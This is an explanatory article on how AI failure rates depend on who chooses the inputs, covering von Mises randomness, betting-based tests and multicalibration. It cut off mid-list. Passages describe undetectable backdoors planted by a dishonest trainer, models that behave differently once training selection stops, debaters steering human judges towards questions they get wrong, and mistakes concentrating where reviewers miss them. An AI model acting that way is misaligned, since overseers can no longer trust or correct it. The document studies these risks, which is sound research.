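# Whether AI model failures can be predicted and exploited by choosing which inputs to send

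## Failure rates and who chooses the inputs

AI models can fail by giving wrong answers, producing harmful text or code, or refusing requests they should grant. Developers usually summarize these failures as a failure rate, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the model fails by a criterion fixed beforehand. A chatbot that gets 950 of 1,000 test questions right has a failure rate of 5% on those questions. People who use, test or attack the chatbot choose other questions, and depending on their choices, they may see a failure rate far above 5% or close to zero. How much they can change the rate depends on which inputs cause failures and what they know about those failures.

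### The inputs behind the number

Engineers faced the same difficulty with ordinary software. They call the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) computes a program's failure probability by adding up the probabilities that a user sends each input on which the program fails. Two people who run the same program can therefore have different failure probabilities if one often sends inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does.

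That sum treats each input as one that either fails or works. A language model generates its words by a partly random process, so the same question can go well on one run and badly on the next. The natural replacement is the per-input failure probability, written p(x): the chance that the model fails on input x when someone runs that same input again. If μ(x) is the probability that the next input is x, then

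failure rate under μ = Σ μ(x) p(x), summed over all inputs x.

The model determines p, and whoever sends the inputs determines μ. A benchmark score reports this sum for the one μ that the benchmark's makers chose. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) interprets the sum, for classifiers, as the share of failures in an infinite series of inputs drawn independently from the operational profile. Someone who picks inputs on purpose is not drawing them this way, so the sum may not match the failure rate that person sees.

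Rare faults show how much failure rates depend on who chooses the inputs. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of ordinary use. In Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. An engineer who cares about ordinary users should therefore fix the more frequent fault first. But someone who knows which input triggers a rare fault can cause that failure at any time.

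Testers also choose their inputs. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which favours hard or suspicious cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which imitates expected use. Testers can still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from deliberately hard cases by weighting each result by how often the input occurs in use divided by how often it occurred in the test. This correction requires a known operational profile, meaning how often each input occurs in use, and nobody has one for an attacker.

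### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each have a 5% failure rate on the same 1,000 inputs. Model A fails on every input with probability p(x) = 0.05, independently on each run. Model B always fails on 50 particular inputs (p(x) = 1) and never fails on the other 950 (p(x) = 0). A single pass through the test gives about 50 failures for A and exactly 50 for B, so their scores look alike.

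Someone now uses a selection rule, a procedure that picks inputs without seeing whether the model fails on them, to pick 100 inputs. Of these, 40 are among B's 50 failures, compared with about five in a random draw of the same size.

| Inputs sent | Model A (expected) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| The 100 that the rule picks | 5% | 40% |
| The 900 that it leaves | 5% | 1.1% |
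| B's 50 bad inputs | 5% | 100% |

On A, the number of failures among the 100 inputs the rule selects will vary, usually between one and nine, but no rule can change its expected value. On B, the same rule multiplies the failure rate by eight, and a person who wants to avoid failures can send only the 900 inputs it doesn't select.

The general relation is short. Let s(x) be the chance that the rule picks x. Then

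failure rate on the picks = average p + Cov(s, p) / average s,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For Model B the covariance is 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.035. Dividing by 0.1, the share of inputs picked, gives 0.35, and adding the average of 0.05 gives 0.40. For Model A the covariance is zero whatever the rule, because p never varies. So a chooser needs two things in order to beat the average: failures that concentrate on some inputs, and a rule that lines up with the concentration. Real models presumably lie somewhere between A and B, and a single average cannot show where.

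If a model fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, its failure rate on a subset containing a fraction q of them cannot exceed ε/q. If ε is 5% and q is 10%, the limit is 50%. If q is 5% or less, the model could fail on every input in the subset. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses this problem in debates between AI systems that come down to small questions for human judges. It assumes that the judges answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. If ε refers to the questions that humans normally receive, this assumption does not make the debate safe, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that the judges mostly get wrong.

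### Who chooses, and what they can see

A user who wants good answers tries to avoid inputs on which the model fails. For example, a pharmacist might let a model draft letters but take dosage questions to a colleague. An evaluator looks for failures to count or fix them, while an adversary looks for failures to gain something, such as instructions the model should have withheld. The evaluator and the adversary may run identical searches, but they use the results differently and often differ in how much of the model they can see.

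The least informed chooser sees only the inputs and has to guess from topic, length or wording which ones will make the model fail. A chooser who also sees the model's outputs can use each answer to pick the next input, and one who does this to cause harm is called an adaptive adversary. A chooser with access to the model's internals can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards an error. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use "whitebox" for full knowledge of the internals and training data, and "blackbox" for an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers, sometimes only a limited number of times. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* instead uses "black box" for an attacker with only general knowledge of the target, and "gray box" for one who can query it.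 *SoK* (2024) avoids these labels and describes attackers by the set of information sources they can consult.

Attackers also differ in which inputs they can send. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who watch for free tolerate lower quality, but the match has to remain watchable. In his slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), however, Goodfellow says that attackers in most scenarios are not limited to naturally occurring inputs, although most research at the time studied small changes to clean images, which he calls a toy game. A test set of ordinary traffic may therefore contain none of the inputs an attacker would send, leaving p(x) on those inputs unmeasured.

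Whether the attacker or the defender moves first also matters. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who commits to a procedure before seeing the defender's model has defined a distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the attacker instead builds each input from the finished model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample, and a defence that worked against earlier attacks may do little against new ones.

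### Random and adversarial errors

A designer who does not know where a model's errors lie has to assume either that they will occur at random or that they will occur at the worst moment. The 1995 computer security paper *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, compares a network under an opponent's control to a computer that gives subtly wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". It contrasts this with Murphy's computer, where programs have to survive only random errors and mistakes, as Bruce Schneier puts it in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

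Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction for machine learning in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). Theory can sometimes bound the total number of mistakes a learner will make while it keeps receiving feedback, but it gives little guidance on when they will occur. Christiano therefore wants systems that survive a small number of errors even if an adversary chooses where they occur. His main reason is that a proof that relies on errors falling harmlessly needs a further assumption about how they fall, and he sees no good candidate for one. He adds that a design that breaks under a few badly placed errors often has another unnoticed weakness, such as training data that leave out the important cases.

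He illustrates this with a scheme of his own. The overseer asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the AI if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues until only a single claim remains, "X is prime", which a person checks by hand. An AI that makes no errors passes by answering honestly. But suppose the AI's only error is classifying 1 as prime. Its answers are all consistent, but the answer for the full range is wrong, and the random splitting reaches the number 1 once in 8,000 attempts. This counts as one mistake for the learner, but it makes thousands of answers wrong before the feedback arrives.

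Christiano offered two cases in which a model's errors could fall where they do most harm without a human adversary, and called both outlandish. In one, training selects a model that performs well only because performing well is how it survives, and the model behaves differently once the selection stops. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in AI systems that do research, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This mechanism is more ordinary and doesn't require the model to scheme, though the paper argues for it rather than measuring it.

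Designing against adversarial errors takes a lot of computation. In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano's follow-up, a second AI may challenge each action the first proposes. The system must ask the second AI R times to make sure a sound challenge comes up. With his example value of R = 20, and a challenger that thinks as long as the proposer, decisions take about twenty times as long. He concedes that even a small R is probably impractical without further reductions in computation.

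Good average performance is also enough in some settings. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines low-stakes settings as those in which no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, from growing faster than ρk√T. The loss per decision then shrinks as 1/√T, so an attacker who finds a weak spot can exploit it only until retraining fixes it. The usual proof of such a bound covers only convex problems. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them on heuristic grounds. The argument no longer applies when a single failure can do lasting damage. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*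 addresses that situation, in which training for average performance may leave rare catastrophic outputs in place and the space of inputs may be too large to search for them thoroughly.

In *Control and security*, a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano proposes a standard between the average case and the worst case, which judges a system by how hard it is to find a bad input. The system should do well on every distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. Dai doubts that testing can establish this. A red team, the people or programs that attack a system to test it, removes the kinds of weakness it can find, and another AI with different abilities may find others.

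### Predicting, finding and profiting

Being able to predict failures is different from being able to find them by trial and error, and neither determines whether the search is worthwhile. Suppose the 50 bad inputs of Model B have nothing visible in common, so nobody can predict them. Anyone who sends inputs in random order will still find one after about 20 tries, as they would with Model A.

Once an input has failed on B, it fails every time, so the finder can reuse it, sell it or publish it. An input that has failed on A still fails only one time in twenty, like any other input, so each further failure takes about 20 more tries. If a try costs one cent, the first failure costs about 20 cents on either model, but the first hundred cost about $20 in total on A and about $1.20 on B. An adversary who needs only one harmful answer has no reason to prefer B, since repeating any request to A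 will eventually produce a failure.

Anderson and Needham describe a bank fraud that could be repeated. A British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but did not tie it to the account number. One criminal found that he could change the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, and the bank had to move to fully online processing. Anderson and Needham also cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most security failures came from blunders in design and management rather than attacks on the encryption itself. Attackers may not exploit a failure they could find if there is an easier way in.

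A user who wants to avoid failures has a harder task than an adversary. The adversary can find failures by trial and error, but the same method exposes the user to the failures they want to avoid, and they may not recognise a wrong answer when they get one. The user therefore needs a way to predict failures before the model answers.

### Scoring a prediction

Researchers call a separate predictor of this kind an assessor. Before the model answers, the assessor estimates the probability that the model will succeed on an input. Researchers judge assessors mainly by the following measures.

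- **AUROC** is the chance that the assessor ranks a random success above a random failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two successes got scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures got 0.7 and 0.2, the success ranks higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0; lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.
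- **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 inputs with a forecast of 0.8, a calibrated assessor sees about 80 successes.

An assessor can be calibrated without being able to tell which inputs will fail. One that gives every input a 95% chance of success is calibrated over all 1,000 inputs on both models, with a Brier score of 0.0475 and an AUROC of 0.5. No assessor can do better on Model A. On Model B, an assessor that uses the selection rule above, forecasting 60% for the 100 picked inputs and 98.9% for the rest, has an AUROC of about 0.87 and a Brier score of about 0.034. An assessor that knew all 50 bad inputs would have an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0. The constant 95% forecast is still calibrated over all of Model B's inputs, but only 60 of the 100 picked inputs succeed.

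## Selection rules and the meaning of unpredictable failure

Model A's failures follow no pattern that a forecaster could use. Mathematicians studying coin tosses and roulette wheels had already worked out what "no pattern" could mean. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises tried to base probability theory on random sequences of outcomes, so he first had to define which sequences are random.

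### Von Mises's two conditions

Take an endless sequence of outcomes, each either 0 or 1. Von Mises called such a sequence a *Kollektiv* if it meets two conditions, which Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, put in plain terms:

1. The share of 1s among the first n outcomes approaches a limit p as n grows.
2. The share of 1s approaches the same p in any subsequence that someone picks without knowing the future.

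The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … meets the first condition with p = 1/2 but fails the second, because taking every other outcome, starting from the first 1, gives only 1s.

Von Mises called a way of picking a subsequence a "place selection". Under his definition, quoted in *Randomness* (Khrennikov, 2015), the decision to keep or drop the nth outcome may depend on the number n and on the outcomes before it, but not on the nth outcome or any later one. One such rule keeps the outcomes at prime-numbered positions. According to *Roots of Randomness*, a detailed defence of von Mises, the probabilist Joseph Doob remarked that this rule's only advantage was to give the gambler more and more time between bets. Another rule keeps each outcome that follows nine 1s in a row, which would suit a gambler who believes that a streak must soon end. A third uses a separate coin and keeps the nth outcome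 whenever that coin lands heads.

Von Mises took his argument for the second condition from gambling houses. A place selection is a betting system in which the gambler bets on some rounds and sits out the rest. If 1s came up more often in the selected rounds, a gambler could make a steady profit by betting on 1 in those rounds at odds set for the whole sequence. Gamblers have tried many such systems without success. Von Mises treated their failure as a law of experience and compared it with the conservation of energy, which physicists could state as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. Vitányi adds in *Randomness* that insurance companies have had the same experience as the casinos.

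### Which rules are admissible

The second condition does not specify which rules count as picking "without knowing the future", and critics soon attacked it for this. Erich Kamke noted that among all increasing lists of whole numbers, one contains exactly the positions at which the sequence has a 1. Picking those positions gives 1, 1, 1, … with a limit of 1 instead of p. Kamke concluded that no sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1 could satisfy von Mises's conditions. Maurice Fréchet repeated the argument at a conference in Geneva in 1937, where most participants were already critical of von Mises.

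Von Mises replied that Kamke's list uses the outcomes it selects, which the definition forbids. *Roots of Randomness* accepts this reply and explains why it persuaded so few people. To a set theorist, every list of positions already exists, so anyone may use it. Von Mises was thinking of a person at a roulette table, who doesn't have the list. On his view, whether a list is admissible depends partly on how it was produced, so a list generated by a second coin is admissible, but the same list copied from the results is not.

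Abraham Wald found a more mathematical answer in the 1930s. He considered countable families of rules, which can be numbered rule 1, rule 2 and so on. He proved that for any such family and any p, there are sequences whose limit stays at p under every rule. There are as many of these sequences as there are real numbers.

A later proof, which uses a lemma of Doob and William Feller, shows why the family has to be countable. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever, and it lands on 1 with probability p. For any single rule, the probability that the selected tosses have a limit other than p is zero. The sum of countably many zeros is zero, so the coin almost surely produces a sequence that passes all the rules. Kamke's collection is uncountable and, for each sequence, contains a separate rule that the sequence fails.

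Wald's theorem doesn't determine which countable family of rules to use. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed admitting exactly the rules that a computer program could carry out. Programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many of them and Wald's theorem applies.

Whether a sequence counts as unpredictable can depend entirely on the family of selection rules. David Champernowne's method joins all binary words, in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, …), into one sequence. If a gambler picks the outcome that follows each occurrence of a fixed pattern, such as 0110, half of the picked outcomes will be 1s in the long run. This is true for every pattern, so the sequence passes every rule of this kind. But a short program can compute any digit of the sequence, and a gambler who runs it can pick only 1s.

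*Roots of Randomness* objects that Church's family is too narrow because it leaves out selection by a second coin, which is not a computable rule but which nobody doubts is fair. It also mentions that one could argue the family is much too large. Von Mises later stopped looking for a single correct family and assumed, in each application, only that the limit stayed the same under the rules that the application needed. *A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) says that most commentators now agree that von Mises's theory is consistent if suitably amended.

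### From coin tosses to model failures

Now let the sequence record what happens when people use a model. At step t the model receives an input x_t, and y_t is 1 if it fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. A selection rule S(x_t, past) gives 1 if it picks the input and 0 if it leaves it out, where "past" means all earlier inputs and outcomes. The rule may use anything about x_t but, as before, not y_t. Von Mises's second condition then becomes

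Σ S(x_t, past) y_t / Σ S(x_t, past) → p,

where both sums run from t = 1 to n, n grows without limit, and p is the limit of the overall failure rate, Σ y_t / n. The left side is the failure rate on the inputs that the rule picks. If the two limits agree, the failure rate is unbiased under S. An evaluator who wants to test this needs results for the inputs that the rule leaves out as well as those it picks.

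The classical rules used only positions and past outcomes, but a person choosing inputs can also read the inputs. Suppose a translation model fails on every legal contract and on nothing else, and contracts make up 5% of the texts it receives. If the texts arrive independently, the record of failures looks like a series of tosses of a coin with a 5% chance of landing on 1. No rule based on positions and past outcomes can select texts with a higher failure rate, but a rule that picks every text headed "Agreement between the parties" could reach a rate close to 100%. The failures therefore form a random sequence in von Mises's sense, even though anyone who can recognise a contract can predict them.

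Kamke's objection is also harder to dismiss for models than for coins. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, whether it fails on x depends only on x. A rule that picks exactly the inputs on which the model fails is therefore a function of x and doesn't need to use y_t. If every function of x is admissible, such a model's failures can be unpredictable only if it always fails or never fails.

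Anyone who claims that failures are unpredictable therefore has to say what the chooser may know and compute. A developer who has a copy of the model and an answer key can run each question privately and pick the ones the model gets wrong. A customer with neither can't do this, so a claim about customers should exclude this kind of selection rule. Even the developer does less well if the model's answers vary from run to run, because a private run is then only a sample. In that case, the most anyone can learn in advance is the probability p(x) that the model fails on input x.

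Let C be a class of selection rules. Failures are unpredictable relative to C if the failure rate among selected inputs approaches the same limit for every rule in C that keeps selecting inputs indefinitely. The larger C is, the stronger this claim. A model's failures can therefore be unpredictable relative to rules based on a question's topic, yet predictable relative to rules that use the model's internals. A single rule with a different limiting failure rate is enough to refute a claim of unpredictability, but supporting the claim requires considering every rule in C.

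Von Mises saw a similar dependence in probability itself. He held that a single event has a probability only as a member of a sequence. *Roots of Randomness* gives the example of Rachel, who might die at 40. She belongs to the sequence of female heavy smokers and to the sequence of sports car drivers, and her probability of dying at 40 is different in each. In the same way, a question in Finnish about a drug dose is both a medical question and a Finnish question, and the model may fail on 3% of the medical questions and 12% of the Finnish ones. Neither figure is the failure probability of that particular question. The per-input probability p(x) avoids this problem because its sequence contains only runs of that one question.

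### Groups of people as selection rules

In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2022) brought von Mises's idea into machine learning, and they say they were the first to do so. They contrast it with the usual assumption that data points are independent and identically distributed, under which one data point gives no information about another. Von Mises's condition instead compares two attributes of the same data points. In their example, some penguins in a colony have flu. The flu is random with respect to sex if the share of sick penguins is the same among females as in the whole colony. Another attribute, such as age, might still predict it.

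Derr and Williamson then apply this to fairness. A group of people is also a selection rule, which gives 1 for each member of the group and 0 for everyone else. Under one common definition, a predictor is fair if it makes positive predictions, such as "will repay the loan", at the same rate in every protected group. In von Mises's terms, the sequence of predictions must keep its limiting frequency under each group's rule. They conclude that fairness in this sense and randomness are the same mathematical property, once somebody has chosen the groups. They do not claim that this property covers everything people mean by fairness.

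Two other common definitions fit the same scheme but use different sequences. One uses only the predictions for people with the same true outcome, such as those who repaid. The other uses only the true outcomes of people who received the same prediction. A definition based on failures would also fit, and could require a speech recogniser to fail equally often on every accent in a stated list.

Their main conclusion is that the data do not determine the right class of rules. Choosing it is a modelling decision and, where the rules describe people, an ethical one. Like von Mises, they insist that the choice should come before the data. For any sequence that has a limit, someone can later construct a set of rules under which it passes. An evaluator who has seen which inputs made a model fail can always do the reverse just as easily, by describing a "group" that contains those inputs and little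 else. This is a less obvious form of Kamke's list. In a fair test, the evaluator therefore fixes the rules beforehand, or at least fixes each decision before its outcome is known. A later section explains how to check many groups at once with limited data.

### Ville's objection

In 1939 Jean Ville showed that selection rules leave some patterns undetected. For any countable family of place selections, he constructed a sequence whose share of 1s approaches 1/2 under every rule in the family, as it should for a fair coin. But the share of 1s among the first n terms of the full sequence is never below 1/2, for any n. A fair coin would produce such a sequence with probability zero, since its running share of heads should cross 1/2 repeatedly.

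A gambler could get rich on this sequence without any system. If she bets one dollar on 1 in every round at even odds, her winnings are the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s, so they never go below zero.

The gambler's winnings also grow without limit, provided that Ville's family includes one more simple rule. If her winnings instead had a highest level to which they kept returning, the next outcome after each return would, from some point on, have to be 0. A rule that picked the next outcome whenever her winnings stood at that level would then pick only 0s from that point on, but Ville's sequence has a limiting frequency of 1/2 under every rule in the family. Place selections don't reveal her profit because it grows more slowly than the number of bets, so the average profit per bet shrinks to zero, and a limiting frequency measures only that average.

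A model could behave in the same way. If its developer claims a failure rate of 5%, the running rate could stay slightly above 5% throughout the model's life while slowly approaching it, and no rule in the family would ever show that the claim is false.

Von Mises accepted the theorem but said he saw no objection in it. *Roots of Randomness* largely agrees with him. Ville was right about gambling systems, but von Mises's conditions are strong enough to derive the laws of probability for finite sequences, which is all he needed them for. Somebody testing a model has a different need because, as Vitányi points out, every real series of trials is finite, and the frequencies could always start to drift afterwards. No finite record can therefore confirm or refute a claim about a limit, whereas a gambler's winnings are a definite sum after any number of rounds.

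Ville's repair replaced the selection rule with a bettor. As Shafer and Vovk describe it, the bettor still chooses when to bet but can also vary how much to bet and on which outcome. Ville called such a strategy a martingale. A sequence counts as random relative to a class of bettors if none of them can turn a finite stake into unlimited wealth without going into debt. A place selection corresponds to a bettor who can only bet in a fixed way or sit out.

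Per Martin-Löf proposed another repair in 1966, requiring a random sequence to pass every statistical test that a computer could carry out. Tadaki (2019) reports in *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* that Martin-Löf thought this was the notion von Mises had been after. A single universal test covers all the others, but Khrennikov notes that nobody can construct it in a usable form, so nobody can check a given sequence against it.

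Even a strong definition of randomness can mislead people who apply it to the wrong sequence. *Roots of Randomness* describes a crooked casino that issues a new coin every morning, each biased towards the house but less so than the last. A state inspector records one toss a day and checks at the end of the year whether the sequence is random in Church's sense, which it very probably is. The inspector then learns of Martin-Löf's definition, which would expose the fraud, but the casino makes the bias shrink faster so that the sequence passes that check too. Meanwhile, the customers toss each day's coin many times and lose money. Similarly, an evaluator who sends one question to each daily version of a model could miss a bias that affects a user who sends ten thousand questions to today's version.

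### Testing a failure rate by betting

Ville's idea also gives a practical test. Suppose a developer claims that a model fails on at most 5% of inputs, whichever inputs people choose. An evaluator suspects that the model fails more often on questions with several negations and writes a rule that picks those questions. Suppose the true failure rate on them is 20%.

The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the developer at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were 5%. A dollar on failure then pays 1/0.05 = 20 dollars if the model fails, and a dollar on success pays 1/0.95, or about 1.05 dollars, if it succeeds. The best bettor, in the sense of the one whose capital grows fastest in the long run, divides all of it in the true proportions, with 20% on failure and 80% on success. The results are

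- after a failure, capital × 0.20/0.05 = capital × 4;
- after a success, capital × 0.80/0.95 ≈ capital × 0.842.

Inputs that the rule leaves out don't change the capital. If the developer's figure of 5% were exactly right, the average multiplier would be 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bettor would expect to gain nothing. If the true rate were lower, the bettor would expect to lose.

At a true rate of 20%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

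0.2 ln 4 + 0.8 ln 0.842 ≈ 0.14 per input.

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at this average pace the capital reaches 20 times the stake after about 21 inputs. Single runs vary a lot. After 20 inputs with four failures, the capital is about 16, and a failure on the next input raises it to about 65. Half of all runs reach 20 within 18 inputs. The mean waiting time is roughly 26 inputs, somewhat longer than the average pace suggests, because the capital tends to jump well past 20.

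Ville's inequality makes a capital of 20 count as evidence. If the bets are fair or worse for the bettor, who starts with 1 and never goes into debt, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the developer's claim is true, the bets are fair and the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a capital of 20. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 20 would end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, but fair bets cannot raise the average above the starting capital of 1. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level.

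The word "ever" is useful in practice because it means the bettor may look after every input and stop at any point. With an ordinary significance test, an evaluator who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. The evaluator may also change the betting rule and the size of the bet as results come in, as long as both are settled before the next outcome is seen. This suits people who choose their inputs based on earlier answers.

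The test depends on a good guess about the true rate. If the evaluator bets as though it were 20% when it is really 10%, the capital slowly shrinks, even though the developer's claim is false. A bettor who correctly guessed 10% would make money, but would need about 145 inputs to reach 20 times the stake. One remedy is to split the stake equally among ten bettors with different guesses and count their total capital. If the true rate is 20%, the bettor who guessed it starts with a tenth of the stake and has to multiply that by 200 to bring the total to 20 times the original stake, which takes about 38 inputs instead of 21. A bettor's loss shows only that this way of betting found no evidence against the developer's claim.

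### Failures that only a key holder can find

Church allowed every rule that a program can carry out, however long the program takes. This is too broad for model failures. If a model fails only on inputs that contain a secret forty-digit number, a program that tries every such number will eventually find the failures, so they are predictable in Church's sense. In practice nobody could wait for the program to finish, but the person who chose the number can cause a failure at once.

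Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) turned this idea into a theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model misbehave. Their theorem assumes that secure digital signature schemes exist, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and no efficient program can forge one. A program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. Nobody has proved that secure signature schemes exist, but much of internet security relies on this assumption.

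Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can take any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and produce a second version with a backdoor. The trainer keeps the key and can use it to change almost any input slightly so that the second version gives whatever answer the trainer wants. An efficient tester without the key can send inputs to both versions and compare the answers for as long as the time limit allows, but the chance of finding an input on which they differ is negligible. This means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

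In the language of selection rules, let S be any efficient rule that does without the key. Then

failure rate of the backdoored version on S's picks ≈ failure rate of the original on the same picks,

with a negligible difference. The original's ordinary mistakes are as predictable as they ever were, and only the planted failures stay hidden. No efficient bettor without the key can make money from the planted failures either. The key's holder has a rule with a failure rate of essentially 100% and can use it at any time. Signed inputs almost never turn up by accident in ordinary use, so the average failure rate hardly moves.

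The result applies to testers who can only send inputs and read answers. Someone who could read the model's code might notice that it checks for signatures. The same paper has a second theorem for this case, which covers some simple kinds of model that depend on random numbers drawn at the start of training. A dishonest trainer can tamper with those numbers so that even an efficient tester with the training data and a full description of the finished model cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. This theorem needs a different assumption, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, and it does not extend to neural networks in general. Both theorems concern failures planted on purpose, so they do not estimate how often ordinary training produces failures this hard to find.

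## Checking failure rates on many subsets at once

An evaluator who lacks the key to a backdoor can check a list of selection rules, though not every efficient one. Each rule selects a subset of inputs, such as legal questions or questions in Finnish. The evaluator runs the model on a sample from each subset and compares the failure rates. The observed rates will differ by chance even if the true rates are all equal, so the evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance can produce.

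### How many cases each subset needs

Take one subset, draw n inputs from it independently and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed failure rate is off by more than a margin e:

P(|observed rate − true rate| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

With k subsets there are k chances to be misled. The probability that at least one observed rate is off by more than e is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. It holds even if the subsets overlap. To keep the total below d, the evaluator sets 2k exp(−2ne²) = d and solves for n:

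n = ln(2k/d) / (2e²) cases per subset.

For d = 0.05, the formula gives these approximate sample sizes:

| Subsets | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 185 |
| 100 | 10,400 | 415 |
| 1,000 | 13,250 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 21,900 | 875 |

Checking 1,000 subsets instead of one takes less than three times as many cases per subset, because the number of subsets, k, appears only inside a logarithm. Halving the margin of error quadruples n, the number of cases needed per subset. Rare subsets also require many more inputs if the evaluator samples ordinary traffic. If Finnish questions make up 1% of the model's traffic, collecting 13,250 of them this way takes about 1.3 million inputs, so it would be better to sample Finnish questions directly.

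Suppose the evaluator counts the full set of inputs as one of the k subsets. Then, with at least 95% probability, all the observed rates are within 2 points of their true values. If a subset's observed rate differs from the overall rate by more than 4 points, the evaluator can reject the claim that failures are unbiased under the rule that selects that subset. If the observed rates differ by 1 point, the true rates may still differ by as much as 5 points. A finite test can therefore show that failures are nearly unbiased, but not that they are exactly unbiased.

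Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold even for a failure rate of 50%, where results vary most. At a true rate of 5%, the usual normal approximation requires about 460 cases for a single subset, compared with 4,600 under Hoeffding's inequality. Both calculations assume that the evaluator fixed n in advance. An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the results look clear can use the betting test described earlier instead.

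### Why the subsets come first

The number k has to count every subset that the evaluator might have reported. Model A fails on each input with probability 5%. If an evaluator sorts 100,000 of Model A's results by topic into 1,000 groups of 100, the average group will contain five failures, but the worst will typically contain about 13. If that group happens to be questions about bridges and the evaluator reports only that group, the reported failure rate will be about 13%, even though another 100 questions about bridges would produce five failures on average.

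The problem is worse if the evaluator chooses the subsets after seeing which inputs failed. A sample of N inputs has 2^N subsets. With k = 2^N and a margin of 2 points, the formula requires more than 860N inputs in each subset, but the whole sample has only N, so no sample is large enough.

Evaluators can still search for groups if they split their results in two. They search the first half as freely as they like, write down the groups that seem to fail often, and test those groups on the second half. Only the groups they carry over count towards k, and with five groups, each needs about 6,600 cases. The description of a group must also apply to inputs the evaluator hasn't seen, so a group can be "questions about bridges" but not a list of the 40 questions that failed.

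### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

So far the claim has been that a model fails equally often on every subset. Few models will satisfy this, since some questions are harder than others. A developer can instead give each answer a score that estimates its chance of being right, and make the more modest claim that the scores are accurate on every subset. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out two versions of this claim in their 2018 research on fairness.

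**Multiaccuracy** requires the average score in each group to equal the share of right answers in that group. Let f(x) be the score, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then, for every group in a stated collection,

average of (y − f(x)) over the group = 0.

**Multicalibration** requires scores to match accuracy at each score level within each group. Among the legal questions with a score of 0.9, 90% of the answers must be right, and likewise for every other score and group. The groups may overlap, so one question can be in both the legal group and the Finnish group.

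Suppose a model answers 200 mathematics questions. Half the answers score 0.9, and 80% of those are right. The other half score 0.5, and 60% of those are right. The average score and the share of right answers are both 70%, so the scores are multiaccurate on this group. They are not multicalibrated, and a user who relies on the answers scored 0.9 will see twice as many errors as expected.

If every answer has the same score, the two definitions are equivalent. Both require failures to be unbiased under each group's rule, which is von Mises's condition for a finite list of rules. When scores vary, multicalibration protects more choosers, because it also covers anyone who picks inputs by both a listed group and a score level.

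Ordinary calibration gives much less protection, as the constant 95% forecast for Model B showed. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model's confidence scores could be too low for questions about US state capitals and too high for academic citations, yet still be perfectly calibrated over both together.

### The audit-and-correct algorithm

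An algorithm can repair scores that fail this test. It needs a calibration set, meaning a sample of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The version that Detommaso and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Round each score to the nearest point on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
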